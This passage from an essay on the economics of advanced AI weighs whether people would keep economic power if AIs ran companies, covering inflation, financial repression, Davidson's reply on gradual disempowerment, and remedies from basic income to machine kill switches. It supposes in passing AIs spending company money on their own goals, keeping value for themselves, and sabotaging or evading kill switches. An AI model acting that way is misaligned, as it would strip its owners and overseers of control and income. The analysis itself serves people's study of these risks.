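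*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and humans could own. It predicts that the owners would object if an AI spent company money on its own goals. Small shareholders already struggle to challenge human managers who do this, and they would find it harder to challenge an AI if they couldn't follow the accounts.

A complex chain of ownership is dangerous only if owners have nobody trustworthy to check it for them. Honest AI auditors could read every contract in the chain, which no pensioner can do today. Governments could also require simple funds that hold shares directly. Owners would be most at risk if the best auditors worked only for the companies they were supposed to check.

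### Whether inflation and repression would still matter

Nobody knows who would control money in an AI-run economy. If elected governments still did, voters could punish them for inflation, as they do now. But AI-run businesses might pay one another in a private currency, leaving savers with money useful mainly for paying taxes and trading with each other.

Whoever controlled the currency would have little to gain from eroding people's savings once those savings were a small part of total wealth. If people owned 10% of all wealth and kept 30% of that in nominal claims, the ten-year inflation surprise that Doepke and Schneider studied would take about 1.2% of total wealth from them. If wealth grew 30% a year, the owners of the other 90% would gain that much from growth in less than three weeks. If people owned only 1%, growth would match the gain from inflation in less than two days.

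This makes a deliberate plan to inflate away human savings unlikely at that stage, but also means that nobody powerful would lose much by letting it happen. Individual companies would still have a motive to underpay human savers. A bank with 100 billion in human deposits would gain 1 billion a year by paying one percentage point less than a competitive rate, even if that is small compared with the whole economy.

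Financial repression could do much more damage than inflation, because fast growth would raise the return that savers miss out on. Suppose a free market would pay savers 25% a year, the law caps the rate at 5%, and there is no inflation. After 20 years, a deposit buys about 2.7 times as much as before, but it is worth only 3% of what it would have been at the market rate. Most savers would see their purchasing power rise every year and might never notice the loss.

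Governments that no longer needed to borrow from citizens would have less reason to cap interest rates or impose the capital controls that make a cap work. But banks and favoured companies could lobby for a cap because they would gain from cheap deposits, as they did in China.

### Davidson's reply

The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people as a group would lose much economic power. People own nearly all capital today, and he argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that when wages disappear, the income will go to the owners of capital. Those owners needn't understand the new economy, because they could hire AIs to invest for them. If these AIs were loyal and as capable as any others, they could manage human money as well as an independent AI managed its own.

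He adds that AIs might save very little even if they earned wages. If an AI earns 30 an hour and its computing power costs 20, it is profitable to run more copies until wages fall close to 20. The AIs then spend almost everything they earn on computing power. If they did earn more, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give it to people.

A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the same argument would show companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs, but some companies do earn more than they spend and turn that into a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close. Taxing the difference could be difficult, because an AI could describe its own consumption as a business expense, much as some companies do now.

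Loyal AIs alone would not stop the human share from falling, because people also have to live on their money. If everyone earns 30% a year but people spend enough that their wealth grows only 25%, their share halves in 18 years, even without bad investments or fraud. Rich people can easily avoid this. Someone with 1 million who spends 50,000 a year, adjusted only for inflation, permanently keeps about 83% of their original share.

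Someone with 100,000 who needs 30,000 a year can only just live on the returns, so the savings never grow. With 50,000, the money runs out in the third year. Davidson's reply therefore supports the claim that some people would remain rich much better than the claim that most would. He himself says that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to matter and that he expects economic power to become very concentrated.

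Current figures support that concern. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means one person has everything. The coefficient for publicly traded stock is above 0.9.

Legal limits on investing are another problem. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so even a perfect adviser could not have bought them shares. Other readers replied that the same rules would keep out most AIs too. The rules therefore explain inequality among people better than they explain AIs overtaking humanity.

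Kulveit also replied that people living on capital depend more on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses theirs may have nothing to live on. If everyone were a pensioner, a moderate loss of property rights could be disastrous.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In it, people have to use AIs that keep more than 99% of the value they create for their own purposes, because anyone who refuses falls behind. He found this coherent but unlikely, partly because people could have millions of AIs work on making better ones. If developers solved that problem, he guessed, a future in which all people lost power would be a tenth as likely as one in which a few people held most of it. He called his notes very rough, so the number deserves little weight, but most savers could lose nearly everything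 in either future.

### How much control each remedy gives

If most people would have too little capital to live on, governments could give them some. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the income. The right-hand column adds a way in which each could still fail:

| Proposal | What people control | How they could still lose |
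|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Rich owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone | Their vote for the government that pays it | A later government changes the formula |
| Sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares for the public | Their vote for the government that runs the fund | The government invests badly or keeps the income |
| Universal basic capital, which gives each person shares | The shares and any votes attached to them | Cheap share issues, or new companies outside the scheme |
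| Universal basic capital with kill switches | The ability to shut some machines down | Sabotage, or new machines without switches |

Basic income is the easiest of these to erode. Trammell and Ho assume that it would be a fixed percentage of GDP, but a government could later link it to consumer prices instead. A payment of 20,000 that started at 20% of output per person would then keep its purchasing power but fall below 0.2% of output per person after 18 years of 30% annual growth. Growiec and colleagues recommend linking basic income to income from capital and funding it with taxes on capital. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that chips and robots are the scarce part of the economy, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners.

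A wealth fund has a stronger position because it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad, and it can vote as a large shareholder. The money still passes through the government, which may want to use it for other purposes. Spain's pension reserve fund, for example, was eventually invested almost entirely in Spanish government debt.

Giving people their own shares removes that intermediary, but millions of small shareholders are bad at working together. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that, for this reason, a democratic wealth fund could in some ways give people more control. A share scheme would also need strong rules against dilution and a way to include companies founded later.

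Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the interest. This would stop people from using up their savings. But if they spent a full return of 30% every year, their capital would stay the same size while the economy grew, and their share would halve in less than three years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest nearly all of the return, which would be hard for people with no other income.

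Governments could also hand out cash and let people buy as much financial security as they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. People might save too little because they were used to relying on wages. Widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person would have too little reason to pay for it on their own. And a large fund could buy into private companies more cheaply than individuals could.

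They also think it may be too pessimistic to assume that people need control over capital. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work has little market value, and this need not stop. But that support rests partly on family ties, as in Patel's comparison with American retirees.

Kill switches are meant to replace the power workers have when they strike. Trammell and Ho recognise the immense risk of building ways to destroy important infrastructure, and include the idea mainly to show how far control could go. The switches would also become less effective as the economy grew. At 30% growth a year, the machines that existed when the switches were installed would make up less than 1% of the total after 18 years, even if none wore out.
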